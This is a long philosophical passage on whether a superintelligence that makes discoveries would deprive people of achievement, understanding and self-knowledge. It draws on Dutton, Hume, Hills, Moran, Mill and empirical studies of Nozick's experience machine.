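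He makes clear that his doubts about AlphaGo concern present machines, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be an agent. A superintelligence might fully understand what it was doing, which would make it harder to exclude from the ranking. His other argument would still apply, because if being the best is worth so little, it does not matter who the better player is.

The comparison with the jet suits Go better than science. Nobody needs a sprinter to reach the finishing line, so nobody would send a jet there instead. If sprinters earned their living by carrying urgent messages, faster machines would put them out of work, however admirable their running was. Jason Polak made a similar point in reply to Lederman, who had observed that nobody gave up the high jump when aeroplanes arrived. Polak wrote that people watch the high jump to see a human being jump, but they want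 intellectual work for its product. Lederman answered that people might come to value intellectual work differently. That is possible for pure mathematics but hard to imagine for medicine.

In Karlan's second reading, which he admits is not close to anything Lee said, the problem is that machines will make achievements too easy. If anyone could memorize the best moves from a program, playing well would stop being impressive. Karlan answers that most human skills are far from their limit. With better training, the best players will surpass today's standard and attempt harder things, as chess players have done since computers overtook them.

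Karlan adds that an achievement need not be difficult for the person who achieves it. His example is SwamPerlman, a being who comes into existence by chance with the abilities of a virtuoso violinist and three seconds later plays a Paganini concerto flawlessly. Karlan counts the performance as a real achievement, but the case is less convincing than that of Hirji's violinist, who had to practise.

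The reply about harder challenges works well when a machine coaches someone who still has to perform, but it helps discoverers less. A Go player who improves can play better games, and each game is new even if a program could have won it. A mathematician who improves with a machine's coaching may find that the machine has already published the harder theorems they can now prove.

Karlan accepts the displacement reading, on which people may give up an activity either because they lose heart, as Lee did, or because nobody pays for it any more. His example is protein folding. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids used to take skill and ingenuity, and biology departments paid people who had that skill because other biologists needed the results. AlphaFold, a program from the company that made AlphaGo, now predicts many of these shapes accurately. The human skill may be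 as worth having as before, but Karlan expects it to become something like a game, which people can play for its own sake but science will not fund. He also imagines a science whose patterns run through hundreds of dimensions, in which people would maintain the machines that make the discoveries.

Displacement will not affect everyone equally. Reaching the top of a difficult field already takes money and time, and Karlan expects people who have these to get the best machines to train with. He compares the likely result to motor racing, where few young drivers get anywhere without a huge investment. Of two players who try equally hard, the one with the better machine will win, much as William outdoes Judith in Hirji's story of the two poets. The effect should be worst where success means beating others, which includes more of science than one might think, since graduate schools and journals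 have limited places.

Karlan allows that the technology could make opportunities more equal if most people could afford it and it helped those who started behind to catch up. Free chess websites come close to this. He doubts that companies would be as generous with systems like AlphaGo or those used in research. His doubt is a forecast about prices and business strategy, and cheap access would remove much of the problem. But unequal access is the only version of Lee's complaint in which some people lose opportunities that others keep. If the complaint is only that no human can be the greatest Go player, every human is in the same position.

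### Finding a theorem and writing a poem

So far the argument has assumed that the machine can already have what the human is looking for. That assumption fits theorems better than poems, because a theorem is the same whoever proves it. A poem isn't there to be found before someone writes it, as the answer to a mathematical question is, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have found it first.

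Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939) takes this thought to its extreme. Menard, a French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write some chapters of *Don Quixote* by arriving at Cervantes's words through his own experience rather than by copying them. He manages two chapters and part of a third. The narrator finds Menard's version much richer. He thinks a phrase that calls history the mother of truth is ordinary rhetoric from Cervantes but a startling philosophical claim from a contemporary of William James. He also finds that the Spanish that was natural for Cervantes is archaic and a little affected in Menard. Borges is partly making fun of critics, but the joke works because the same words can mean different things when different people write them. One could still insist that Menard has only produced a second copy of an old book.

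Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, defends the same idea more soberly. He wants to explain what is wrong with a forgery that nobody can tell from an original. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom the critics had ignored, took revenge by forging Vermeers. In 1937 a leading authority declared one of them Vermeer's masterpiece. Arthur Koestler and others have argued that discovering a painting is a forgery should not change how much we admire it, because it looks the same as before.

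Dutton answers with the example of a Liszt recording. A listener called Smith is thrilled by the pianist's speed and control, until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks he is right to be disappointed, because he had been admiring what he thought the pianist had done with ten fingers rather than the fast sounds themselves. According to Dutton, every work of art is in part a performance, even a painting that has hung in a museum for centuries, and we can't understand it without some idea of the problems its maker had to solve. For instance, Italian painters of the fifteenth century had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, and we appreciate their colours better if we know that they had to make this combination work. Dutton thinks a forgery is bad because it misrepresents what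 somebody achieved.

On this view, the name of the artist matters less than the kind of achievement. Dutton thinks that some decent stanzas by Keats would need little reappraisal if they turned out to be Shelley's. They would need much more if they turned out to be a machine's. In a comment that Dutton prints in a note, the philosopher Kendall Walton says that if God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was too easy. The same might be true of a superintelligence's sonnets, however beautiful.

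Suppose a superintelligence knows a poet so well that it can predict, word for word, the poem she will write next month about her mother's death. It stores the text and tells no one. If Dutton is right, she loses nothing when she writes the poem, because predicting it is a different achievement from writing about her mother. But suppose the machine shows her the text a week before she would have begun. She can then copy the poem, change it or give it up, but she can no longer write it as she would have. Disclosure can therefore pre-empt a poem as well as a proof, though a machine can give away a theorem without ever having heard of the mathematician, whereas to spoil this poem it would have to target this particular poet.

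In art, a style can be invented only once. Dutton quotes the music theorist Leonard Meyer, who says that Beethoven's late style was both a discovery and an achievement, and that anyone who came later could only imitate it. If this is right, a machine that published work in every promising new style would leave artists with fewer styles to invent. An individual work would still belong to its maker and its time. A composer today can write a moving string quartet in an old style, and a poet can write a good sonnet, though neither can be the one who invented the form. This would change little for most artists, because most never invent a style.

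The bigger threat to artists is probably the loss of an audience. Lederman expects that no human would be among the great writers or sculptors of a superintelligent age, and that people would fill their lives with the machines' work. Whether human writers would keep any readers depends partly on how much readers care who wrote a work.

### The same text with a different label

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, offers some evidence on this from short pieces of writing. It reports 16 preregistered experiments with a total of 27,491 participants, who rated samples written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was the author and others that a person was. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when participants believed a machine had written the text, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. As Raj told PsyPost,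 this difference is not evidence about the quality of machine writing, because the text was the same under both labels.

The participants who thought they were reading a human author were in Smith's position before his friend told him the truth. Smith then lost all his enthusiasm, whereas in these experiments the label lowered ratings only modestly on average. In one experiment with 2,753 participants, it lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment, but in another with 2,755, it reliably lowered only enjoyment. A reader may care more about the author of a novel she loves than about the author of a few paragraphs in an online survey, where the human alternative was often "a participant in a prior study".

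Some of the details fit Dutton's account well. Participants also rated a text lower when they were told that a person had written it with a machine's help. In several of the experiments, they thought the supposedly machine-written text had taken less effort, and when Raj and colleagues controlled for this, the penalty disappeared or reversed. We would expect this result if readers were judging an achievement as well as a piece of prose. It isn't proof, because people who dislike a text for some other reason may also assume that little work went into it.

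In an experiment with 864 participants, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the authorship label made no significant difference to how many did. But the label by itself also had no significant effect on how appealing they found the text, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people would pay for human writing.

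## What cannot simply be handed over: understanding and self-knowledge

People can still try to understand a result after a machine has published it, even though they can no longer be the first to find it. How much understanding makes up for that loss depends on what they wanted from the search, which philosophers were already arguing about in the eighteenth century.

### Searching for truth and having it

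The German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing valued searching for truth more than possessing it. In *Eine Duplik* (1778), a title Nisbet (2012) translates as *A rejoinder*, he replies to a defender of the resurrection story and says that a person's worth lies in honest effort to reach the truth. He argues that effort extends our powers, while possession makes us "passive, indolent, and proud" (English version from the quotation site Quotewise). Lessing says that if God offered him either all truth or only the drive to look for it, on condition that he would go wrong for ever, he would choose the drive.

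In this story, God already has every answer, and that doesn't bother Lessing. Many scientists of his century also believed in an all-knowing God and still thought their discoveries worth making. But Lessing has to choose only once, and after that God tells him nothing. Someone with a superintelligence at home could change her mind at any time and ask it for the answers.

Lessing's condition that the searcher must always err is also harsher than his point needs. It is hard to see how a mathematician would extend her powers by producing false proofs forever, and most people who love searching want to find something occasionally.

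In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that truth pleases us mainly because of the effort we put into finding it. We can learn that two bodies are equal by measuring them with compasses or by a mathematical demonstration. We are about equally sure either way, but only the demonstration gives much pleasure. Hume says we would get little entertainment from someone who merely told us the proportions of lines and angles, even if we trusted him completely. The same would be true of a superintelligence that published only its results.

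Exertion isn't enough to make discovering a truth enjoyable; the truth must also have some importance. Anyone can make up algebra problems endlessly, but few mathematicians enjoy doing so. Hume was puzzled that some scholars ruined their health pursuing truths they thought useful to the world, though they cared nothing for the world. He compared them to a man who inspects a city's fortifications and takes pleasure in how well they would protect the inhabitants, even if he hates those people. The thought of usefulness adds little pleasure directly, but it holds our attention, and without attention we don't enjoy the exertion.

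Hume words this second condition in two ways. He says that the truth must be important, and also that the scholars would lose all relish for their studies if they were convinced that "their discoveries were of no consequence". When a machine has already proved a theorem, the theorem is as important as it was before, but a human rediscovery of it may have no consequence at all.

Hume's comparison with hunting favours the milder wording. A very rich man enjoys shooting partridges but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because partridges are fit for the table. He could easily buy a partridge, and he ignores chances to make ten times the profit elsewhere. So his attention depends on partridges being worth having, and hardly at all on whether he needs this one. Similarly, a mathematician could stay absorbed in an important theorem even if a machine already had a proof of it. *Hume on Curiosity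 and Value of Truth* (2006), a blog essay, suggests that Hume borrowed the comparison from Pascal, who remarked that hunters would not want the hare as a gift.

However, the poultry shop is far from the moor. If a servant walked beside the hunter and offered him a dead partridge each time he raised his gun, the hunter would probably go home. Hume counts uncertainty among the pleasures of the hunt. He also says that people will give up a sure gain to gamble, but don't enjoy playing for nothing. A mathematician who leaves the machine's answer unread gives up a sure gain too, and she needs something to play for. The theorem's importance may be enough for some people, as long as they can avoid thinking about the machine, but others will feel that they are playing for nothing.

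Hume also describes a kind of curiosity that takes no effort. Some people have an insatiable desire to know their neighbours' business, though they must rely entirely on others for the information. He traces this to the discomfort of doubt, which certainty relieves. Plenty of interest in famous unsolved problems is probably of this kind. Someone who has wondered for years whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would welcome a trustworthy "yes".

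### Being told and understanding

A child can have a truth without understanding it, though Lessing and Hume both write as if a person either had a truth or was still looking for it. *Epistemic Value and Achievement* (Whiting, 2012) adapts an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in which a father tells his small son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

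According to Pritchard, the boy lacks a sound explanatory story about how the cause and the effect are connected. Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, makes this more precise with an idea from Bradford Skow. Someone who is told that Suzy threw a rock because Billy had been ignoring her can still ask, "What does that have to do with it?" To understand why Suzy threw the rock, that person also needs the answer to this question.

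Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, describes understanding by what it enables people to do. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*. On her account, a person who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances,

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude that *p* from the information that *q*;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, where the facts differ a little;
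5. give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

The boy can repeat his father's sentence, but he couldn't say whether a frayed toaster cable is dangerous too. The fourth and sixth abilities are the hardest to fake, because a memorized explanation covers only one case.

Pritchard (2008), in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value*, argues that the proper goal of inquiry is understanding rather than knowledge. Mathematicians such as William Thurston have said much the same about their subject. This would explain why, as De Toffoli and Duede argue, an answer alone does not solve a mathematical problem.

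### Euclid's proof with the text in hand

Even a short proof with nothing hidden leaves the reader a lot to do. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and in modern notation his proof takes four lines.

Take any finite list of primes, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.
Let *N* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ + 1.
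Some prime *q* divides *N*, and *q* is not on the list.
So no finite list contains every prime.

A pupil who trusts her textbook now knows that the primes never run out. To understand why, she has to fill in the third line herself, by working out why a prime must divide *N* and why that prime is not on the list. The smallest divisor of *N* greater than 1 has to be prime, because any smaller factor greater than 1 would also divide *N*. That prime is not on the list because *N* is one more than a multiple of every prime on the list, so dividing by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

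She may still get it wrong. Pupils often think that *N* itself is always prime, because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 are both prime. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof shows only that the prime factors of *N* are not on the original list. She might also ask whether adding 2 would work as well as adding 1. It wouldn't, because the list 2, 3 would give 8, whose only prime factor is 2, which is already on the list.

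Hills's fourth ability is more demanding. Every prime except 2 is either one more than a multiple of 4, like 5 and 13, or three more, like 7 and 11. With this ability, she could adapt Euclid's argument to show that there are infinitely many of the second kind. She would multiply her list of such primes together, multiply the product by 4 and subtract 1. The result is three more than a multiple of 4. Multiplying numbers that are one more than a multiple of 4 always gives another number of that kind, so at least one of the result's prime factors must be of the second kind, and it can't be on her list.

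The obvious version of the argument fails for primes that are one more than a multiple of 4. If the pupil's list contains only 5, then 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both of those primes are three more than a multiple of 4. (There are infinitely many primes of the first kind too, but proving it takes another argument.) A pupil who can see why the trick works for one kind and fails for the other understands Euclid's proof much better than someone who can only recite it.

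Her teacher could write out every one of these steps, but at some point she has to make an inference herself. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles writes down a further premise, that if the others are true the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on for ever.

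She can also learn from the proof without being given more text. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, a psychologist who studies explanation says people usually picture learning as getting new information from a book, an expert or the world. But someone can also learn by trying to explain something, without receiving new information, as the pupil does who discovers that adding 2 fails without consulting anybody.

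The pupil also gains some independence. Someone who has only heard that there are infinitely many primes has to trust whoever told her. Once she can work through the proof herself, it doesn't matter whether she got it from Euclid, a website or an unreliable machine. This advantage is greatest in mathematics. Outside it, a person who understands how faulty wiring starts fires, for example, must still take somebody's word that the wiring in her house was faulty.

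### A teacher who makes it easy

Suppose, though, that a superintelligence is also a perfect teacher. It knows what the pupil believes and where she will go wrong, and it shows her 30,031 when she needs it. She understands Euclid's proof in five minutes. Harder theorems take longer, but she rarely feels stuck. Is her understanding still worth anything?

Pritchard holds that understanding is valuable for its own sake because it is a cognitive achievement. He defines achievement more loosely than Bradford does, as a success that is due to a person's ability and that involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability. When Sherlock Holmes reads a room at a glance, that counts as an achievement because it takes great ability, even though it takes little effort. If a perfect teacher removes the obstacles and supplies most of the ability, the pupil's understanding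 no longer seems to be an achievement, and so seems to lose what made it valuable for its own sake.

Whiting thinks Pritchard is wrong to locate the value of understanding in achievement. In Whiting's example, he walks past his lettuces, sees slugs on them and understands why the lettuces are failing, without having to overcome any obstacle. If noticing slugs takes "a significant level of ability", then so does nearly everything, and even picking up a mug of tea would be an achievement. If it doesn't, then people can understand things without achieving anything. In another version, his son has already worked out what is wrong with the lettuces and tells him. Whiting still understands why they are failing, but any credit goes to his son.

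A defender of Pritchard could answer that the lettuce example is too easy, and that nobody will ever learn algebraic geometry by glancing at it. Lawler thinks Whiting's arguments can be answered, but reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, which is that people can get at least some explanatory stories, and not just bare causes, by being told them. That seems right, because Euclid's proof is an explanatory story and nearly everyone who understands it learned it from someone else.

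Whiting's other argument, which matters more here, is that achievement could explain at most why it is good to *come* to understand something, not why it is good to understand it afterwards. This is because whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but sitting on the summit is not, even if the only way to sit there is to climb. Similarly, graduating and being a graduate may both be good, but in different ways.

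By this reasoning, the perfect teacher takes away most of the pupil's achievement in coming to understand the proof, but the pupil keeps the full good of understanding it. She can still explain the proof, adapt it and see where it fails. Whiting grants that understanding is valuable but doesn't say why. A perfectionist can say it is valuable because a person who understands a proof exercises her reason each time she thinks it through, however she came to understand it. She would have that good even if the machine could install the understanding directly in her brain, though she would have learned nothing in the ordinary sense.

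There are limits to what any teacher could do. At ten minutes a page and eight hours a day, a reader would need more than fourteen years to get through the 250,000-page proof claimed for the Riemann hypothesis, and by the end she would have forgotten the beginning. A perfect teacher would look for a shorter proof, but there may not be one. Logicians have shown that, in any given formal system of the usual kind, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Humans may therefore never understand some truths, however well the machine explains them, and reserving those questions for humans wouldn't help either.

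This is rather awkward for the report's argument. Disclosing answers does less damage to understanding than to achievement, which gives us a reason to reject part of step 2. The value of understanding also counts against step 4, because someone who wants above all to understand the world benefits from hearing as much as possible from the machine, as clearly as possible. Keeping the machine out of number theory would delay her understanding.

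Good teachers do withhold answers, and the puzzle with six matchsticks would have taught very little if the teacher had drawn the pyramid on the board. If working through a problem unaided makes a pupil better at the next one, the perfect teacher will leave her alone with it. But it can withhold the answer to one problem from one pupil, and tell her when she asks. The benefit of working unaided is therefore a reason to set exercises, and it doesn't require any question to stay open for everybody.

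### Being told who you are

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a paper in *Ethics*, objects that Hills's account is too narrow to explain why first-person experience matters so much to moral understanding. Someone who has never been humiliated might explain perfectly well why it is wrong to humiliate a child, and pass all six of Hills's tests. Most of us would think that a person who remembers being humiliated as a child understands something more. If some understanding depends on first-hand experience, we should expect to find it in people's understanding of their own lives.

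Suppose a twenty-two-year-old woman is wondering whether to become a nurse. A machine that has collected data on her since childhood forecasts that nursing will suit her, and its forecasts of this kind are almost always right. What would she lose by asking for the forecast?

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), separates two questions that a person can ask about her own mind. She answers the theoretical question from evidence, as she would for anybody else, and the deliberative question by making up her mind. Asked whether she intends to take a job, she normally thinks about the job rather than studying her past behaviour. Moran borrows Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and estimate from his record how long it will last. If that is all he does, he has already stopped treating it as a resolution,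 because whether he gambles tonight is up to him.

People ordinarily know what they intend by forming the intention themselves, and no machine can give them that knowledge. A machine could tell the woman that she will choose nursing, and she might believe it, but until she decided, she would only have a prediction about herself. If she waited to see whether it came true, she would be treating her decision as something that happens to her.

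This objection is weaker against the forecast she asked for. "Nursing will suit you" predicts how her life would go, and she can use it as one reason when she decides, as she might use the salary or the hours. She may even set it aside because something else matters more to her than being suited to her work. Moran's distinction supports a complaint only if the machine substitutes a forecast for her decision, or she does so herself out of laziness.

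L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that you have to go through to know what they are like, some of which also change what you care about. Paul's main example is having a first child, though she begins with the offer of becoming a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful, but they are speaking as vampires, and you can't imagine what they are describing. Paul argues that you can't make such a choice rationally in the way people usually hope to, by imagining and comparing what each life would be like for you.

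Surveys of parents don't solve this, partly because they describe parents in general. An accurate machine would remove that part of the problem by making a forecast about one particular woman. But she still couldn't imagine the life she was choosing, and "suits you" may not have a single meaning. Suppose she would be very glad of a child if she had one, and equally glad of her freedom if she didn't. The machine could forecast both correctly without telling her which of the two people to become, because there may be no fact about that to report.

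Paul proposes that people can choose such experiences to find out what they are like, whether or not they turn out to be pleasant. A superintelligence's answers can't replace this kind of discovery. Even if it told a woman everything there is to know about childbirth, she would still have to go through it to learn what it is like for her. But fewer choices involve this kind of discovery than Paul's examples might suggest. Someone choosing between two hospitals where she has worked already knows what each is like, and a good forecast would be useful to her.

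In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends "experiments of living" on two grounds, which a superintelligence would affect very differently. The first is that nobody knows in advance which ways of life are good, or for whom, so people should be free to try them and let others learn from the results. An accurate machine would make many of these experiments unnecessary. Mill remarks that a man can't get a coat to fit him unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is hardly easier. Mill was arguing for the warehouse, a wide range of lives to choose from. A machine that knew each person well would do the tailor's job instead, and it might recommend a greater variety of lives than custom ever allowed.

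Mill's second ground is that people develop judgement, discrimination and firmness of purpose only by choosing, as they develop muscles only by using them. He concedes that someone could be led along a good path without choosing it, but asks what that person's comparative worth would be. This is close to perfectionism, and it gives the woman a reason not to consult the machine about everything, though not a reason to avoid it entirely. Mill also says that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before us, and that a grown person should use and interpret other people's experience in her own way. A forecast could be part of that experience if she still had to judge what to do with it.

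The case for telling her is strong. Experiments in living take time and money, usually the experimenter's own. She might train for years, find that she can't bear hospital wards and start again at thirty with debts. Nobody thinks that a patient has missed a chance of self-discovery when a skin test shows that she is allergic to penicillin. Better information helps people to choose what they want, and Mill's argument is much too weak to justify keeping it from them for the good of their characters.

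But there is more to learn beyond the verdict with a career than with an allergy. If the woman knows only that nursing will suit her, she is like the boy with the burned house. She can't say whether midwifery would suit her too, or what she should look for if the hospital closes. Someone who has tried three jobs and disliked two of them often can. The machine might explain all this too, and if it did so skillfully enough, she could understand herself better at twenty-two than most people do at sixty. As with Euclid, she would have the understanding without the achievement of working it out, though she would also have been spared a good deal of misery.

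In one respect she is better placed than the mathematician. A mathematician who wants an unsolved problem needs everyone else to leave it unsolved, or at least to keep quiet about the solution. The woman can just decline to ask. She may lose something by refusing, but her refusal seldom deprives a patient of a cure. She can't easily prevent other people from asking about her, though. If the nursing school runs the same forecast and turns away applicants who are likely to leave, those applicants never get to find out for themselves. An applicant who would have hated the wards and learned something from hating them loses that chance, even if she never consulted the machine.

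## The experience machine and the result machine

The applicant whom the nursing school turned away might ask for a simulation instead. A machine could stimulate her brain so that she seemed to spend three years on the wards. She might learn a lot about herself, but she would never have nursed anybody. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used such a device to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He then imagined two more devices, and the second of these is the most like a superintelligence that does our science.

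### Three machines

Nozick (1974) wrote "The Experience Machine", a short passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, as part of a discussion of animals. To work out whether an animal's feelings are the only limit on what we may do to it, he asked the same question about people. The reader imagines floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain that give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her next experiences from a large library. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

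Nozick expects her to refuse, and he gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the tank confines them to a man-made world, while many hope for contact with something deeper.

Nozick considers that the experience machine's only fault may be that it does nothing for the user's character, so he adds a transformation machine, which turns people into the sort of person they would like to be, provided they remain themselves. Surely, he says, nobody would use it to become witty and courageous and then enter the experience machine. An effect on the world might still be missing, so he adds the result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and contributes the user's share to any joint activity.

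Someone who used all three machines would have the character she wanted and would feel as if she were writing her novel, and the world would have the novel. Nozick is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us", and he suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality. He takes the result machine to show that wanting to make a difference, like wanting good experiences and a good character, doesn't fully explain our reluctance to use the machines. This is more a suggestion than an argument. He never says outright that everyone would refuse the result machine, and people with urgent practical aims might well accept it.

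### Which machine a superintelligence resembles

If a superintelligence designs a vaccine, real people stop getting ill, and nobody has to enter a tank. Nozick's worry about contact with reality may count in the superintelligence's favour. He objected that the tank offers nothing deeper than people can construct, whereas a superintelligence might tell us things about the universe that no human would ever have found. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he adds that we want particular kinds of contact with reality, including exploring it and changing it ourselves. Someone who reads the superintelligence's physics is in contact with reality but hasn't done the exploring.

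His point about doing things applies more directly, because under displacement people would have the results of science without doing any science, just as they would with the result machine. The clause about joint activity also applies. A result machine could add a mathematician's lemma to a proof by forty people, but she would still not have worked with any of them.

A superintelligence isn't exactly like the result machine. The result machine produces what its user would have produced, so its output depends on her abilities and interests. A superintelligence would prove a mathematician's theorem even if she had never been born. Nozick's reader can also leave the result machine switched off, but a mathematician can't switch off a superintelligence that somebody else is running. Even if she refuses to use it, its answers may still appear in the journals.

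Most people already own small result machines and aren't disturbed by them. A dishwasher produces the same clean plates its owner would have, and she doesn't feel that it is living her life for her. She might feel differently about a machine that read bedtime stories to her children exactly as she would have read them. So the example counts against machines only where people want to do the activity themselves as well as have it done. Many mathematicians see proving theorems as being like reading the bedtime story, while for a patient waiting for a drug, research is more like washing the dishes. Both can be right about their own interest in the work, so the result machine is a much better argument for the value of doing research than for stopping a machine from doing it.

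### Testing the intuition

Philosophers long treated the experience machine as close to a refutation of hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, that confidence broke down after about 2010, when researchers began to ask different versions of the question.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they had been in an experience machine all along by mistake and could now leave or stay. According to the wording in the blog essay *a response to experience machine* (2022), those who stayed would forget the conversation. The study had three main versions, with 24 students for each. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that when students were told nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. When real life was a maximum-security prison, 13% did.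 When they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only 50% did.

De Brigard explains these answers by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He thinks the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, so their refusal is no evidence that they value reality. (The Internet Encyclopedia gives 13% as the share who would leave the machine, without mentioning the prison. It is hardly surprising that few students wanted to go there.)

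The version with no information about real life is more revealing, and it is some evidence against De Brigard's explanation. Status quo bias should have kept those students in the machine, but 13 of the 24 chose the other life, even though all they knew in its favour was that it was real. With so few people, though, the share of students in general who would choose it could easily be anything from about a third to nearly three quarters.

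Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, points out that De Brigard never put Nozick's original question to his own students. Weijers included it among seven versions of the scenario that he gave to first-year philosophy and marketing students, one per student. Of the 79 who got Nozick's version, 66 (84%) chose reality. But about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had stipulated that everyone else could plug in too.

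Weijers then removed such distractions and asked what a stranger should do. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine and had most of his best experiences there. Of the 77 students who answered, 55% thought he should choose the machine. In his conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 percentage points of the total 40-point shift to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralizing the status quo. Status quo bias has had most of the attention, but by this breakdown it may explain less than a third of the shift. Its true share could be larger, since choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. Weijers concludes only that his last version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

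People's answers also depend on how the scenario delivers pleasure. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasurable experiences and another that improves a person's overall functioning. While 29% accepted the machine, 53% accepted the experience pill. As the Internet Encyclopedia notes, this pill changes how people feel, not what they perceive. A mathematician who took it would still be proving real theorems and would enjoy the work more, so someone who cares a great deal about reality could still accept the pill.

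Weijers later surveyed adults in the United States through an online work platform. He asked 140 of them what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on others, and 58% said they should stay out of the machine. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, and only 32% of this group would stay out. Neither choice would have reunited them with their real family and friends, because each machine held one person and simulated everyone else. It seems that many people would prefer convincing simulated company to a real life without the people they know.

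Weijers (2019) uses these figures in *There's No Place Like Home* to argue that continuing relationships matter to people more than reality does. He allows that this preference may not be a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith had already made a similar objection to De Brigard, whose students would lose everyone they knew if they unplugged. If Smith is right, staying in the machine can be a reasonable way to keep something valuable. The newer figures come from slides, not a full paper, so they warrant some caution.

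Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39% of the others.

### How much of the argument survives

The experiments seriously weaken the claim that nearly everyone would refuse the machine because reality matters. In the fairest comparisons, people are divided. But a person who would give up reality for a much happier life may still think that reality is worth something, just as someone who leaves a job she loves for twice the salary may have valued the job for more than the money.

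A comparison between two equally pleasant lives would test this more directly. In a study by Richard Rowland, described in the Internet Encyclopedia, more than 90% of participants chose the real life for a stranger, but they had no option to say the two lives were equally good. A committed hedonist might also choose the real life in case hedonism is false, since doing so would sacrifice no pleasure.

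Kelly Inglis (2021) returned to a machine that offers more pleasure than ordinary life. She described a future in which every sentient being uses it to feel constant bliss, without a simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future to aim for. The rest may have cared about reality, but they may also have found the idea dull or repulsive.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the experience machine. He also discusses users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. The evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as his title, because the results are compatible with the view that contact with reality is one good among several and that people will sometimes trade it for others. The argument for protected inquiry relies on Nozick only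 for this view, though a good that people would trade away is a weak basis for an entitlement.

None of these experiments asked whether people would hand their work to a result machine, and status quo bias could affect that answer too. We can check for this bias by imagining the reverse case, in which machines have always done all the science and people have always read the results. Somebody now proposes giving medical research to humans, although cures would then arrive decades later. Few people would be likely to vote for this. They would probably be more open to giving humans some pure mathematics, which would not harm patients. If so, attachment to the present arrangement explains part of the discomfort with machine science, but perhaps not all of it.

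### Open rediscovery and staged discovery

A mathematician who proves a theorem that she knows a machine has already proved is still in touch with reality, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine. Her proof works, she uses her own skill, and she has no illusions about whether anyone needs the result. She may still wonder what purpose the work serves.

Suppose a government wants to keep mathematicians from feeling redundant. It sets up an institute where a superintelligence chooses problems to suit each researcher and hides the answers it already has. The director tells a new researcher that nobody has solved her problem and that engineers are waiting for the solution. After six years she solves it, wins a prize, and receives a thank-you letter from a fictitious engineer.

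Much of her life at the institute is real. She proved the theorem competently and with great effort, so on Bradford's theory her achievement has all its essential value. But she is proudest of the help she believes she gave the engineers. She is partly in an experience machine, because she didn't help them any more than a person in the tank helps the friends she seems to meet.

Nozick's later book has an even closer example, in which a man takes pride in his art while critics and friends only pretend to admire it and laugh at him behind his back. Nozick says few of us would wish such a life on our children, however satisfying they found it. The artist wants real admiration, not just the belief that he has it. The researcher is luckier, because her proof is good and a colleague could praise it sincerely. If the director has fooled her colleagues as well, nobody is laughing at her. Nozick considers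 a shared illusion of this kind, with everyone floating in the same tank, and finds it perhaps less objectionable, but still objectionable.

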